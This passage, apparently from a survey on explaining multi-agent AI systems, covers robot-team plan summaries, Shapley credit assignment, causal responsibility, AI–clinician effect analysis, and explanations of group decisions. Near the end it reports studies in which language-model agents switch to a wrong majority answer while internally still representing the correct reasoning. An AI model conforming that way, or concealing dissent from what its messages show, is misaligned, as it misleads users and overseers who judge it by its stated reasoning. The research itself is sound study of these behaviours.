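F makes no difference, so the program can shorten this to "A and B". Running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions, which is another reason to filter out irrelevant ones first. In the 2022 tests, the unfiltered method failed to answer a "when" question within an hour for a warehouse team of 19 robots, while the filtered method answered it in about four seconds.

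E needs different treatment because the logs don't show whether it came before C. C might depend on E, so the program treats E as already done when it makes the comparison. If E is still in the shortened formula, the user learns that the robots must complete A and B before C, and *may* also need to complete E.

For a "why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the robots don't do C, and the program reports what is missing compared with the situations in which they do. If only A is done, the program would answer that B must also be completed, and that E may need to be. For a "what" question, the program lists the tasks that come directly after C and adds the unordered tasks as possibilities. Here it would answer that the robots will do D after C, and may do E.

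"May" here can mean either that the robots do E before C in some runs and after it in others, or that they always do E first but no log records the order. A planner would want to know which is true, and accurate timestamps would often be enough to tell.

"Must" needs more caution, because it means only that the recorded runs contained no exception. If the team always does A before C, the program will report that A must come first, even if the robots could do C without it. The 2023 program had the same weakness. It reported that the robots "cannot" remove the obstacle until the fire is out, but its extra runs came from the same policy, so they couldn't reveal a possible order that the team never used. An engineer could check by putting the robots next to the obstacle while the fire is still burning.

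The word "will" can also mislead, because the program lists every task that directly followed C in any diagram. A task that came next in one run out of 100 is therefore listed among the tasks the team will do next.

### The size of the summaries

No earlier method summarised decentralised teams, so Boggess and colleagues adapted CAPS as a baseline. They drew one graph for each robot from 100 runs and placed the graphs side by side. To get baseline answers to questions, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot's graph and combined the results. The table gives the figures for the largest team in each of four simulated settings.

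| Setting | Points and arrows per Hasse diagram | Points and arrows in baseline graphs | Conditions in "when" answer | Conditions in baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9 robots, 7 tasks) | 8 and 7.9 | 534 and 525 | 9 must, 2 may | 54 must |
| Food collection (9 robots, 9 tasks) | 10 and 10.8 | 723 and 714 | 13 must, 11 may | 104 must |
| Warehouse (4 robots, 19 tasks) | 20 and 19 | 1,274 and 1,270 | 0 must, 153 may | 267 must |
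| Doors opened by pressure plates (7 robots, 6 tasks) | 7 and 6 | 265 and 258 | 8 must, 3 may | 20 must |

The diagrams are much easier to read, but each covers one run while the baseline covers 100. In search and rescue, all 100 runs produced different diagrams. Together those diagrams have 800 points, more than the baseline's 534.

Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. That works if the team has a few regular plans. In search and rescue, no diagram occurred twice, so the "most frequent" one would be an arbitrary choice. They also point out that the number of arrows took only six different values across the 100 diagrams, which they take as a sign of underlying regularity. This is weak evidence, since "A before B" and "B before A" have the same number of arrows but describe opposite plans.

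In the warehouse, every condition came out uncertain, which Boggess and colleagues attribute to how little the robots' work was synchronised. A list of 153 things that may need to happen is no use to a warehouse manager, though it is less misleading than the baseline's 267 firm requirements. If the four robots do work independently, a better answer would be that the order mostly doesn't matter, but the program cannot generate that answer.

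### What people could do with them

In the study of summaries, twenty people each answered six questions using the new summaries and six using the baseline. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. On average, people got 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline.

The participants saw a table of who did what, a list of ordering rules in plain English, and the three most common plans with their frequencies. They did not see a Hasse diagram, so the result supports giving people the table, rules and plans, but does not show whether they could read the diagram.

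Although participants answered more accurately with the new summaries, they rated them higher for completeness but not significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, trust or the other three qualities. They gave these ratings after being told their scores. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 study, which compared charts with animations of the same run. People answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations, yet rated the charts significantly higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked the movement in the animations and, in the later study, the baseline's familiar flowchart style. A developer who asked users which summary they liked could easily miss the one that helped them more.

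A separate study of 21 people tested the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. Participants did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question, took no longer, and this time rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities. For the "why not" questions, participants read why a task had failed on one map and then predicted whether it would succeed on another. This is close to the prediction test that Langley and colleagues proposed.

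The comparison again favoured the new method. In one sample question, participants select every task that *could* happen after a robot checks the stairs. The new method's answer lists the fire as a possibility, while the baseline's lists only tasks presented as certain. People can evidently use information about uncertainty when they have it, but a baseline that also included some would have been fairer.

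### Which parts of the pattern matter

An accurate summary can still leave out whatever makes the team successful. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) check for this by turning the summary into instructions and having the agents follow them.

Researchers recorded 1,000 runs of a trained team of four tanks in the video game StarCraft II. Their program groups similar runs, divides each typical run into short intervals, keeps the actions that at least two tanks take, and merges repeats. In its summary of one winning strategy, the tanks move away from the enemy, spread out, move away again, advance, and then all fire at one enemy after another in a fixed order.

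The original policy won 93.7 percent of its battles, and tanks that followed the summary won 93.2 percent. Wai and colleagues then altered the instructions. Changing the directions in which the tanks spread out reduced wins to 88.1 percent, changing a later movement reduced them to 69.9 percent, and removing the spreading out altogether reduced them to 19.8 percent. These tests are better evidence than frequency alone, because they distinguish the steps the team needs from those it only tends to take.

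However, a script that wins as often as the policy may work differently. The policy responds to what each tank observes, while the script's commands depend on the time. The two can perform equally well here because this battle varies little from run to run. If the enemy approached from another side, the policy might adapt, but the script would still send the tanks in the same directions. Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to rate the explanations. The median scores were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, but they didn't test whether anyone could predict what the tanks would do.

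### Why the team learned the pattern

Boggess and colleagues tried their 2025 method on teams whose robots had shared information during training and on teams whose robots had learned separately. It worked on both because it uses only records of what the robots did. For the same reason, it can't explain why the robots learned to act that way. A team that followed a hand-written list of instructions could produce the same diagrams.

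If a rescue team always goes to the victim first, the diagram will show the victim at the top, but not why the team goes there first. The reward for the rescue may be larger than the others, or the victim may be closest to where the robots start. The robots may also have stumbled on the rescue early in training and never explored the alternatives enough to find a faster order. The diagram also doesn't show how much each robot contributed to the result, since it only names the robots that took part in each task.

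Montese complains that explanations of agents are often disconnected from theories of explanation based on causes and purposes, which is also true here. This hardly matters to some users. A firefighter working around the robots, for example, only needs a reliable pattern to know where they will go next. But an engineer who wants the team to start with the obstacle needs to know what to change. Raising the reward for clearing the obstacle might work if rewards determined the order, but would be less likely to help if the robots had never discovered the alternative.

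The engineer could find out by training more teams. If ten teams with different random starting points all rescue the victim first, the order probably comes from the task or the rewards, and moving the victim or changing the reward for the rescue would help show which. If half start with the obstacle, the original order was probably an accident of training. Training these teams would take far more computation than drawing a diagram. A diagram of 100 runs takes less than a second to draw, whereas some teams in the 2025 study could train for up to 400 million steps.

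## Dividing credit and blame for a joint outcome

A chart of the rescue team's work shows which robots took part in each task, but not how much each one contributed to the result. Someone deciding which robot to repair first would want a number for each robot's contribution. A hospital would want the same kind of number to work out how much a doctor and the software that advised the doctor each contributed to a patient's death.

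### Sharing out what a team earns

The original purpose of the Shapley value is closer to dividing a team's earnings among its agents than to splitting a loan score between income and debt. Suppose agent A earns 2 points alone, B earns 2 and C earns nothing. A and B together earn 6, A and C earn 4, B and C earn 2, and all three earn 10.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
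| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

The shares add up to 10, apart from rounding. C earns nothing alone and adds nothing to B, but it gets 1.67 because it helps whenever A is present.

As with the loan score, the shares don't show how much of the total comes from the combination, which here contributes 6 of the 10 points. For this reason, *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) reports a synergy score alongside the Shapley values.

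A quicker method is to remove each agent from the full team in turn and measure the loss. Here the losses are 8 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. The ranking is the same, but the losses add up to 18, so they can't be shares of the 10 points the team earned. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses this kind of shortcut for teams of language-model agents, because estimating every agent's credit in full would take too much computation. It masks one agent out of a recorded run and measures the change in reward.

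### Taking an agent out of a running team

To find out what A and C earn without B, an analyst has to decide what happens in B's place. The result can depend heavily on how the remaining agents react.

Suppose the rescue team earns one point for each task. If the robots adapt to whichever teammates are available, the drone and either ground robot can rescue the victim (1 point), the two ground robots can clear the obstacle and put out the fire (2 points), and all three robots can complete all three tasks (3 points). No robot can score alone. The Shapley values are 0.67 for the drone and 1.17 for each ground robot.

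Now suppose the robots stick to their habits. The drone and Ground 2 always go to the victim first and wait for each other, while Ground 1 goes to the obstacle and waits for Ground 2. Without the drone, Ground 2 never leaves the victim and the team scores nothing. The drone and Ground 2 are the only pair that can score, and they earn 1 point. The Shapley values are now 1.17 each for the drone and Ground 2, and 0.67 for Ground 1. The drone now gets more credit than Ground 1, reversing their earlier order, although a full team would behave identically in both cases.

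Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tested three substitutes for an absent agent: copying the actions of a randomly chosen teammate, acting at random, and doing nothing. In a game where three predators chase a prey, they gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the predators' Shapley values followed the order of their speeds. This is a useful check, though counting catches would have given the same ranking.

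In their other, more informative game, six agents harvest apples and have to avoid stripping the trees, because a bare tree stops producing fruit. One agent had a Shapley value close to zero, and in replays it wandered without picking anything. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at around 450, as expected from its Shapley value.

In the apple game, Shapley values depended heavily on what replaced the missing agent. Values computed with a substitute that does nothing differed by an average of 73 points from values computed with one that copies a teammate, a large gap given that an equal split of 450 points among five agents would give each 90. Heuillet and colleagues prefer the substitute that does nothing, because agents that move at random can strip trees and lower the whole team's reward. But a motionless robot can also affect the outcome by blocking a corridor or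 leaving a partner waiting, so an agent's Shapley value means little unless we know what replaced it.

Each added agent doubles the number of subsets, so Heuillet and colleagues sampled subsets at random. When the predators had equal speeds, the estimates differed from the exact values by about 5 percent on average. Sampling still took about ten hours on a six-core processor for the apple game, with 1,000 samples for each of five agents.

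An agent can receive a high share of the credit without doing much of the visible work. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), language-model agents propose ways of solving a task and vote on the proposals, and the winner then does the task. Without shared memory, the largest agent always had the highest Shapley value, even where the system chose other agents more often, because the largest agent also helped judge the proposals.

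*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) gives negative shares to agents that make a team worse, but it uses Shapley values only when the team succeeds.

### Which agent matters at each moment

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values can't explain a single game or a particular action, because they average over many games. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates each agent's importance at each step.

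EMAI trains a program that decides at every step which agents' actions to replace with random ones. The program earns a bonus for each replacement but has to keep the team's total reward close to its normal level, so it learns to replace actions that hardly matter. The less likely the program is to replace an agent's action, the more important that agent is at that moment.

To test EMAI, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of whichever agent it ranked highest at each step. In all seven tasks, which included battles, football and navigation, this changed the team's reward more than randomising the actions of the agents that three other methods ranked highest. But EMAI was trained for this kind of test, since it learns from the effects of random actions.

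Other tests were more independent. In a battle between 27 units and 30 enemies, the researchers added noise to the observations of the agent that each method ranked highest. The team's reward fell by 1.41 when EMAI ranked the agents and by at most 0.48 when another method did. They also replaced the chosen agent's action with one that had worked in a similar situation in a high-scoring game. In a football counter-attack, this raised the reward by 1.44 with EMAI and by 0.07 with the next best method.

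In the battle, EMAI picked out units on the flanks that were spreading out to surround the enemy. Someone watching only who shot whom could easily miss them. Chen and colleagues also showed marked replays to 36 people, and 75 percent thought EMAI's choices best matched their intuition. Agreement with intuition is weak evidence for EMAI, because its most interesting choices are the ones people would overlook.

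A random action is also an odd baseline. A driver on a straight road would seem very important because random steering would cause a crash, even if the driver had no real decision to make.

### Whether an action caused this outcome

Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened "but for" someone's action. The study of such questions about single events is called actual causality. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how the but-for test can go wrong when agents react to what has already happened.

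In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always poisons it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance, and the victim would still have died. Saving the victim requires changing what the assassin does both times, so the but-for test counts *not* poisoning the water the second time as part of the cause of death.

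The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this with a definition of causation that lets us hold some actions fixed as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that the assassin does nothing at the second chance, removing the first poisoning saves the victim, so the first poisoning alone is the cause.

But holding actions fixed can create a different problem. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin who is watching poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of death. Yet the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome, because the assassin would have switched to the water.

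Triantafyllou and colleagues start with the smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome. They then check whether each agent in that set would have had the same information when it acted as it actually did. If so, its action is part of the cause; otherwise, the changed action is only a condition under which the cause matters. In the water example, the assassin would have found the water clean instead of poisoned at the second chance, so only the first poisoning is a cause. In the bodyguard example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice isn't a cause.

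### How an agent can lower its own share

A measure based on work by Hana Chockler and Halpern gives each agent a degree of responsibility for an outcome. For each cause of the outcome, we divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its conditions. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these ratios.

For the assassin with two chances, the cause contains one action and the conditions contain one, so the assassin's responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only at the first chance has a responsibility of 1. The more determined assassin gets the lower score, so an agent could reduce its responsibility by planning to do more harm if its first attempt failed.

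Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting the agent's own actions among the conditions, which gives both assassins a responsibility of 1. They also average over every cause of the outcome, with adjustable weights, instead of using only the highest result. A cause that includes none of the agent's actions counts as zero, so an agent who takes part in more of the causes tends to have more responsibility.

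The correction doesn't cover backup plans that involve someone else. Suppose an accomplice has instructions to poison the water if the assassin doesn't. The accomplice's action still counts as a condition, so the assassin's responsibility falls to 1/2, and the accomplice, who never had to act, has none. This matters for software because one agent can easily assign a backup task to another.

The researchers tested their definitions on a card game in which two agents play against two opponents. In each round, the team whose two cards have the higher total wins a prize. In one five-round draw, the researchers found 19 combinations of causes and conditions that explained why the agents had not won. Which agent bore most of the responsibility depended on how the researchers weighted these combinations, so the causes alone don't settle who is more responsible.

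In half of the six-round games, at least 2 of the agents' 12 actions were causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition but conditions under that of Triantafyllou and colleagues. The largest total change in the agents' responsibility from correcting for this kind of disagreement in any game was 50 to 112 percent, depending on the measure. The test shows that the choice of definition matters, but not that Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition is right, because it uses that definition as the standard. They also assumed full knowledge of the agents' policies and of every chance event, and searched only for combinations of up to four actions.

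### How one decision reaches the outcome

An action can be critical because of what it does directly or because of how other agents react to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. Suppose treatment fails but, according to the simulation, would have succeeded if the AI had recommended something else. The other recommendation may have been better for the patient, or so poor that the clinician would have overridden it with a treatment that worked.

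A related paper, by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separates these possibilities with three quantities:

- Y₀ is the actual outcome.
- Y₁ is the expected outcome if the action had been different and everything else had followed from that.
- Y* is the expected outcome if all later decisions had changed as they do in Y₁, but the environment had responded as if the original action had been taken.

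The total effect of changing the action is then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y* − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Y*)

The part in the first bracket travels through later decisions, including the agent's own. The part in the second travels through the environment.

In one experiment, a language model controls which objects two robots collect and where they deliver them. Crossing some squares loses the team points, but far fewer if the robot is carrying an object of the same colour as the square. In one run, both robots collected pink objects and the team scored 183.2. When the researchers made robot 2 pick up a green object instead, the language model sent it to the green delivery point by a different route and the team scored 199.0, so the total effect of the change was 15.8 points.

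To find Y*, we keep robot 2 on its new route but score it as if it were still carrying the pink object. It lost 55 points on the coloured squares with the green object and would have lost 190 with the pink one, given the same luck. The difference is 135 points, so Y* is 199.0 − 135 = 64.0.

| Part of the effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Through later decisions | 64.0 − 183.2 | −119.2 |
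| Through the environment | 199.0 − 64.0 | +135.0 |
| Total | 199.0 − 183.2 | +15.8 |

The new route was a good choice only because the robot was carrying a green object. These figures are for a single run, whereas Triantafyllou and colleagues average over many runs and give later rewards less weight.

The formula works because it measures the environment's part after the later decisions have already changed. Measuring that part with robot 2 kept on its old route with the green object would give the wrong total. Robot 2 would then have lost 280 points on the coloured squares instead of 100, an effect of −180. Adding this to −119.2 gives −299.2 instead of 15.8.

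The researchers then use Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents. Robot 2 gets all of it. The language model changed robot 2's instructions but gets none, because the method sets each robot's actions directly. If robot 2 keeps its old actions, the new instructions have no effect, and if it takes its new actions, those already reflect the new instructions. An agent that only gives orders can therefore strongly influence a team and receive no credit, which is a serious drawback for studying systems where one agent directs the others.

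In one failed sepsis treatment, the patient would have had an 82 percent chance of recovery if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and, instead of mechanical ventilation, given drugs that raise blood pressure. About 54 percent of this effect came through the patient's condition and 46 percent through later decisions by the AI and the clinician.

The researchers also examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have prevented a failure. When they measured the effects through the AI and the clinician separately, the sum could differ from the combined effect by as much as 95 percent. Shapley values always added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more. It reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI, because a clinician who accepts every recommendation has no independent influence on the treatment.

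### What records can't settle

Even perfect statistics may not show what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and someone dies after taking the first. With these same cure rates, the second drug would not have helped if both drugs cure the same patients, but it would certainly have saved this patient if they cure opposite halves.

Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming that luck works in the same direction whatever the agents do. In the drug example, this means the same patients respond to both drugs. Researchers can't check this assumption from the cure rates. They also have to rank the possible outcomes and actions. In a test where the true answers were known, *Agent-Specific Effects* found that a wrong ranking could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulation, five other rankings led to similar conclusions, which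 is encouraging but doesn't show that the assumption is true of real patients.

### Credit, reasons and blame

These measures answer different questions, so an agent can score high on one and low on another.

| Measure | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | An agent's average contribution to the team | What happened in a particular run |
| Importance at each step | How much the result would change if the agent acted at random | Whether the agent had a sensible alternative |
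| Degree of responsibility | How critical an agent's actions were to one outcome | What the agent intended, and how well it could foresee the result |
| Effect decomposition | How changing one action would have affected the outcome | Why the agent chose that action |

None of them gives an agent's reasons. The drone's share of 0.67 doesn't explain why it went to the victim first, and the share would be the same if the drone had gone there by accident.

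Causal responsibility is also different from moral blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their decomposition could help assign blame. In the sepsis case, about 26.5 percent of the effect of the clinician's decision came from how the AI would have responded later. The researchers argue that if the clinician couldn't have predicted those responses, the clinician should receive only the remaining 73.5 percent of the blame.

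That is a reasonable way to discount effects nobody could foresee, but we can't tell from the simulation which effects those were. A clinician who had used the AI for a year might have predicted its responses quite well, while one in their first week might not have been able to predict even the patient's.

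## Explaining a group decision by the preferences and arguments behind it

Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, argue that group decisions about whose wishes come first need their own kind of explanation. If a system serves one person, that person usually knows its goal, such as finding the fastest route. If it serves several people, none of them knows what the others asked for or how the system weighed their requests, so they may need an explanation even if the algorithm is ordinary, transparent optimisation.

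### Two teachers and one classroom

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob share a classroom, and each has to teach for four hours.

| | Prefers | Can also teach | Cannot teach | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 to 2 | 8 to 10 | After 2 | 8 to 12 |
| Bob | 10 to 3 | 9 to 10 and 3 to 4 | Before 9 or after 4 | 12 to 4 |

Alice might ask why she has to start at 8. The teachers need eight hours in total, and only eight are available, from 8 to 4, so they have to use every hour. Bob can't teach at 8, so Alice must.

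That doesn't explain why she also teaches at 9, even though Bob could teach then. But if he did, both teachers would have a gap in their day. If they have to teach without a break, this is the only possible timetable.

Suppose Bob asks why he has to teach until 4, and the reason is that Alice can't teach after 2. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the system should tell him this, and whether it matters if the two are friends or have never met. If they are the only two teachers, leaving out Alice's name wouldn't help, because Bob would know that "nobody else was available" refers to her. In a school with 30 teachers, that explanation would reveal much less. Either way, the system can keep the reason for Alice's limit private, since Bob doesn't need it to check the timetable.

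Sometimes the system can give a less revealing explanation. In another example, Bob shares a taxi with Alice, who gets out first. The system could tell him that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, or that she teaches at 8 and would be late if he were dropped off first. The second explanation reveals her job and schedule to a stranger.

Kraus and colleagues suggest generating several explanations and using machine learning to pick the one likely to satisfy the user most. They assume that the system gives only true explanations, but a true explanation chosen to please can still mislead. For example, a taxi company could always tell Bob that he saves $10 by sharing, without mentioning that it could have dropped him off first.

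### Explaining who gets what

People don't always find it fair to divide a group's earnings by Shapley value. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, present X-SHAP, a program that breaks the division into smaller ones that are easier to accept. We can apply it to the team of agents A, B and C that earned 10 points, with Shapley values of 4.67, 3.67 and 1.67.

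| Source of the points | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra when A and B work together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra when A and C work together | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra when all three work together | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total | 10 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

In each row, agents who contribute nothing get nothing, and the others share equally.

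Nizri and colleagues asked 630 people to rate the fairness of Shapley divisions on a seven-point scale. The study used six three-player games and six explanation conditions, including one with no explanation. Divisions explained with X-SHAP received an average rating of 5.32, and they were rated higher than those presented with the other methods in every game. Adding a written explanation to each smaller division made no significant difference, so the breakdown into smaller divisions seems to account for most of the improvement.

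In a preliminary test, people rated two very simple divisions 5.76 and 5.83 when the money went to the players who had contributed, and 2.5 and 2.13 when it went to the players who had contributed nothing. People can therefore recognise a plainly unfair division. But the main experiment included only Shapley divisions, so it did not test whether a neat breakdown would make people accept an unfair one.

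Ratings were lower in the three games where the breakdown included negative numbers. Suppose a pair of gloves is worth $12, one person has a right glove, and two others each have a left glove. X-SHAP counts $12 for each possible pair, then subtracts $12 because only one pair can exist. The owner of the right glove gets 6 + 6 − 4 = $8, and the others get 6 − 4 = $2 each. Nizri and colleagues prove that some games can only be broken down this way by using negative numbers. The breakdown can also be long, with up to 1,023 parts for ten agents.

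### Explaining who won

Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus studied explanations of election results in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022). Each of their 465 participants played one of 29 voters ranking three brands of cereal, and received a bonus that depended on how highly they ranked the winner. The winner was never their first choice. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw reasons written by other people, and some saw reasons that a program chose from six facts about the votes, such as which brand had the fewest last-place votes.

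Both kinds of explanation raised satisfaction and acceptance, by 13 to 22 percent of the gap between the average score without an explanation and the maximum of 5. They helped most when a participant's least favourite brand had won. Only the program's explanations significantly reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won.

However, the researchers had picked the winners by hand, and they didn't tell participants what rule decided the election. They used each of two sets of votes twice, with a different winner each time. The program found true facts in favour of both winners, though none of those facts was the reason the brand had won.

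Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, set a stricter standard. Their program has to show that an outcome follows from general principles of fair voting. Suppose that three friends are choosing a restaurant. Two of them rank Thai first, Italian second and Greek third, and the other has the opposite ranking. The program can justify choosing Thai in three steps:

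1. If only the first friend voted, Thai should win, because it is her favourite.
2. If only the other two voted, all three restaurants should tie, because their rankings cancel out.
3. If two groups have any winners in common, those should win when the groups vote together. The only winner in common is Thai.

Boixel and Endriss prove that the same set of principles can never justify two different outcomes for the same votes. However, someone who wants a particular outcome may be able to choose a set that justifies that outcome, because different sets can justify different outcomes.

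Boixel and Endriss tested the program on all 216 possible elections with three voters and three options. In 204 of them, one option beat each of the others head to head, and the program could justify its victory in one step using the principle that such an option should win. Some people find that principle too complicated or unconvincing, so they also tried without it, and the program found a justification in 168 of the 204. The program never justified different outcomes for the same election, but it couldn't have, because in elections this small one voting rule satisfies all seven principles they used.

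Finding every justification for one outcome took 5 to 30 minutes. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, by Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, presents a faster method for real decisions. The length of a justification may be a harder problem than the time it takes to find. The justifications in the 2020 tests had at most eight steps, but *Explainable Voting* points out that nobody will read one with a thousand steps.

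A justification for a group decision can be logically valid yet unrelated to how the group made it. *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* warns that explanations of outcomes can hide bias for this reason, and recommends explaining the procedure instead. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) combines both kinds of explanation in a system for awarding grants. Voters and groups have virtual budgets, and a project wins funding only if its supporters can jointly afford it. Each funded project comes with a receipt showing how much support came from individuals and how much from groups. The receipt explains the decision well because the payments it lists determined the outcome.

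### Turning a discussion into a graph

Agents built on language models often discuss a question before they answer it, which leaves a record of arguments as well as votes. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) uses such arguments to explain a risk assessment. A coordinating agent runs a panel of expert agents, typically five to eight, that write sections of a shared report. A program divides the report into claims, and a classifier decides whether one claim supports another, attacks it or does neither. The result is an argument graph in which points are claims and arrows show support or attack. A hundred claims make 9,900 ordered pairs to classify, so users can limit the comparisons to nearby sections.

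Suppose the report contains three claims about a pump:

- **A:** The pump can safely run overnight without supervision.
- **B:** The pump's sensor fails in cold weather.
- **C:** Engineers have replaced the sensor with one that works in the cold.

Claim B attacks claim A, and claim C attacks B. A set of claims is acceptable if none of its members attack each other and the set counter-attacks anything that attacks it. A alone is not acceptable because it doesn't attack B, but A and C together are acceptable because C does. If the report didn't include C, B would be acceptable and A would not.

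Support also affects which claims are acceptable. In the system that Cakar and Kristensson use, anyone who accepts a claim must also accept whatever it supports. If "the pump ran all last summer" supports A, then an attack on A also threatens the claim about the pump, even though that claim may well be true. In reports where most claims support one another, a single attack can therefore affect claims only distantly connected to its target, which Cakar and Kristensson say makes the calculations difficult.

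The graph also depends on the classifier. In tests on short argumentative texts, the classifier found about 70 percent of the attacks, and 89 percent of the attacks it reported were real. If it missed C's attack on B, the claim that the pump is safe would be rejected.

Users can add facts to the graph to see which claims those facts contradict. Cakar and Kristensson tried this with facts they wrote to contradict particular statements in a report, and the program found the contradictions. This test doesn't show how often the program would miss a real error or flag a correct claim. They also did not test whether the graphs helped anyone judge a report.

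### Is the argument the explanation?

Cakar and Kristensson argue that people can't observe one another's brains, so society judges people by the arguments they give. They think we should judge AI the same way and ask for "verifiable reasoning chains, not mechanistic transparency". They add that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP don't show that an output is correct.

This is a good argument for deciding whether to accept the report. An engineer deciding whether to leave the pump on needs to know whether the sensor works, and which agent raised the problem, or why, hardly matters. But the argument is weaker for explaining why the panel reached its conclusion. People don't judge one another only by their arguments either. A judge who gives sound reasons for a ruling still has to step aside if a relative is a party to the case.

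The graph in this system also leaves out part of the discussion. Each expert consists of one agent that proposes ideas and another that criticises them, and the system doesn't save their messages to each other. The coordinator then reviews each section before adding it to the report. An objection that an expert raised and then dropped would not appear in the graph.

One report's graph had 12 supporting arrows for every attacking one. Cakar and Kristensson attribute this to the way risk reports build on earlier points, and found a ratio of four to one in a 2008 US presidential debate. But they note that a language model's writing depends on the text before it. The graph doesn't show whether the experts agree or are just going along with what the others have written.

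Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, avoid this problem by having several models answer the same question without access to one another's work. The system saves every answer word for word, and another model then combines them. Anyone who doubts the result can check the saved answers to see where they differ.

The combined answer may still hide the disagreement. In one case, three models wrote podcast scripts about an immigration operation, and the model combining them had instructions to prefer details that appeared in several scripts and drop conflicting ones. One script mentioned that advocates were worried about racial profiling. The others didn't contradict this, but the final script left it out. A listener couldn't tell that anything was missing, though an auditor could find it in the saved drafts. Models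 kept apart can also still share assumptions, which was the problem that worried Jang and Sundar.

### Persuaded or outnumbered

Agents that read one another's answers may change their own because the arguments persuade them or because they are outnumbered. Ni and Zou (2026) studied this in *Silent Dissent* with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After an agent answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Depending on the model, 8 to 90 percent of agents switched to the wrong answer.

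The agents never mention the intermediate step, here Spain, in these discussions. Ni and Zou looked for it in the agents' activations, using the same kind of readout as Anthropic's. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the intermediate step. Of the 100 words these agents were most ready to use, the intermediate step was one 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated word was. In the fourth model, the step showed up clearly only when the agent couldn't see its own earlier answer.

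Ni and Zou do not conclude that the agents still believed their first answer. Strengthening the pattern for the intermediate step sometimes brought that answer back in two models but had no effect in the other two. Still, a graph built from the messages would show four agents in agreement, but not any dissent that remained inside one of them.

Whether agents can see their own earlier answers also affects how often they give in. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's first answer from it, the share that gave in rose from 8 to 89 percent for one model.

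*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of an agent's seven peers were allies against the wrong answer. Among small models, 28 percent went along with the wrong answer when they had no allies, 25 percent when they had two, and 3.5 percent when they had four, which is a majority. The small models seemed to follow whichever side had more peers. Large models conformed much less, and each added ally further reduced their conformity.

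*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of seeing other agents' answers from the effect of seeing their reasons. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. Whenever they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasons. This produced 5,200 cases.

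| When the agent changed its answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| After reconsidering alone | 1,923 |
| Not alone, but after seeing a peer's answer, which it adopted | 960 |
| Only after also seeing the reasons for a peer's answer, which it adopted | 487 |

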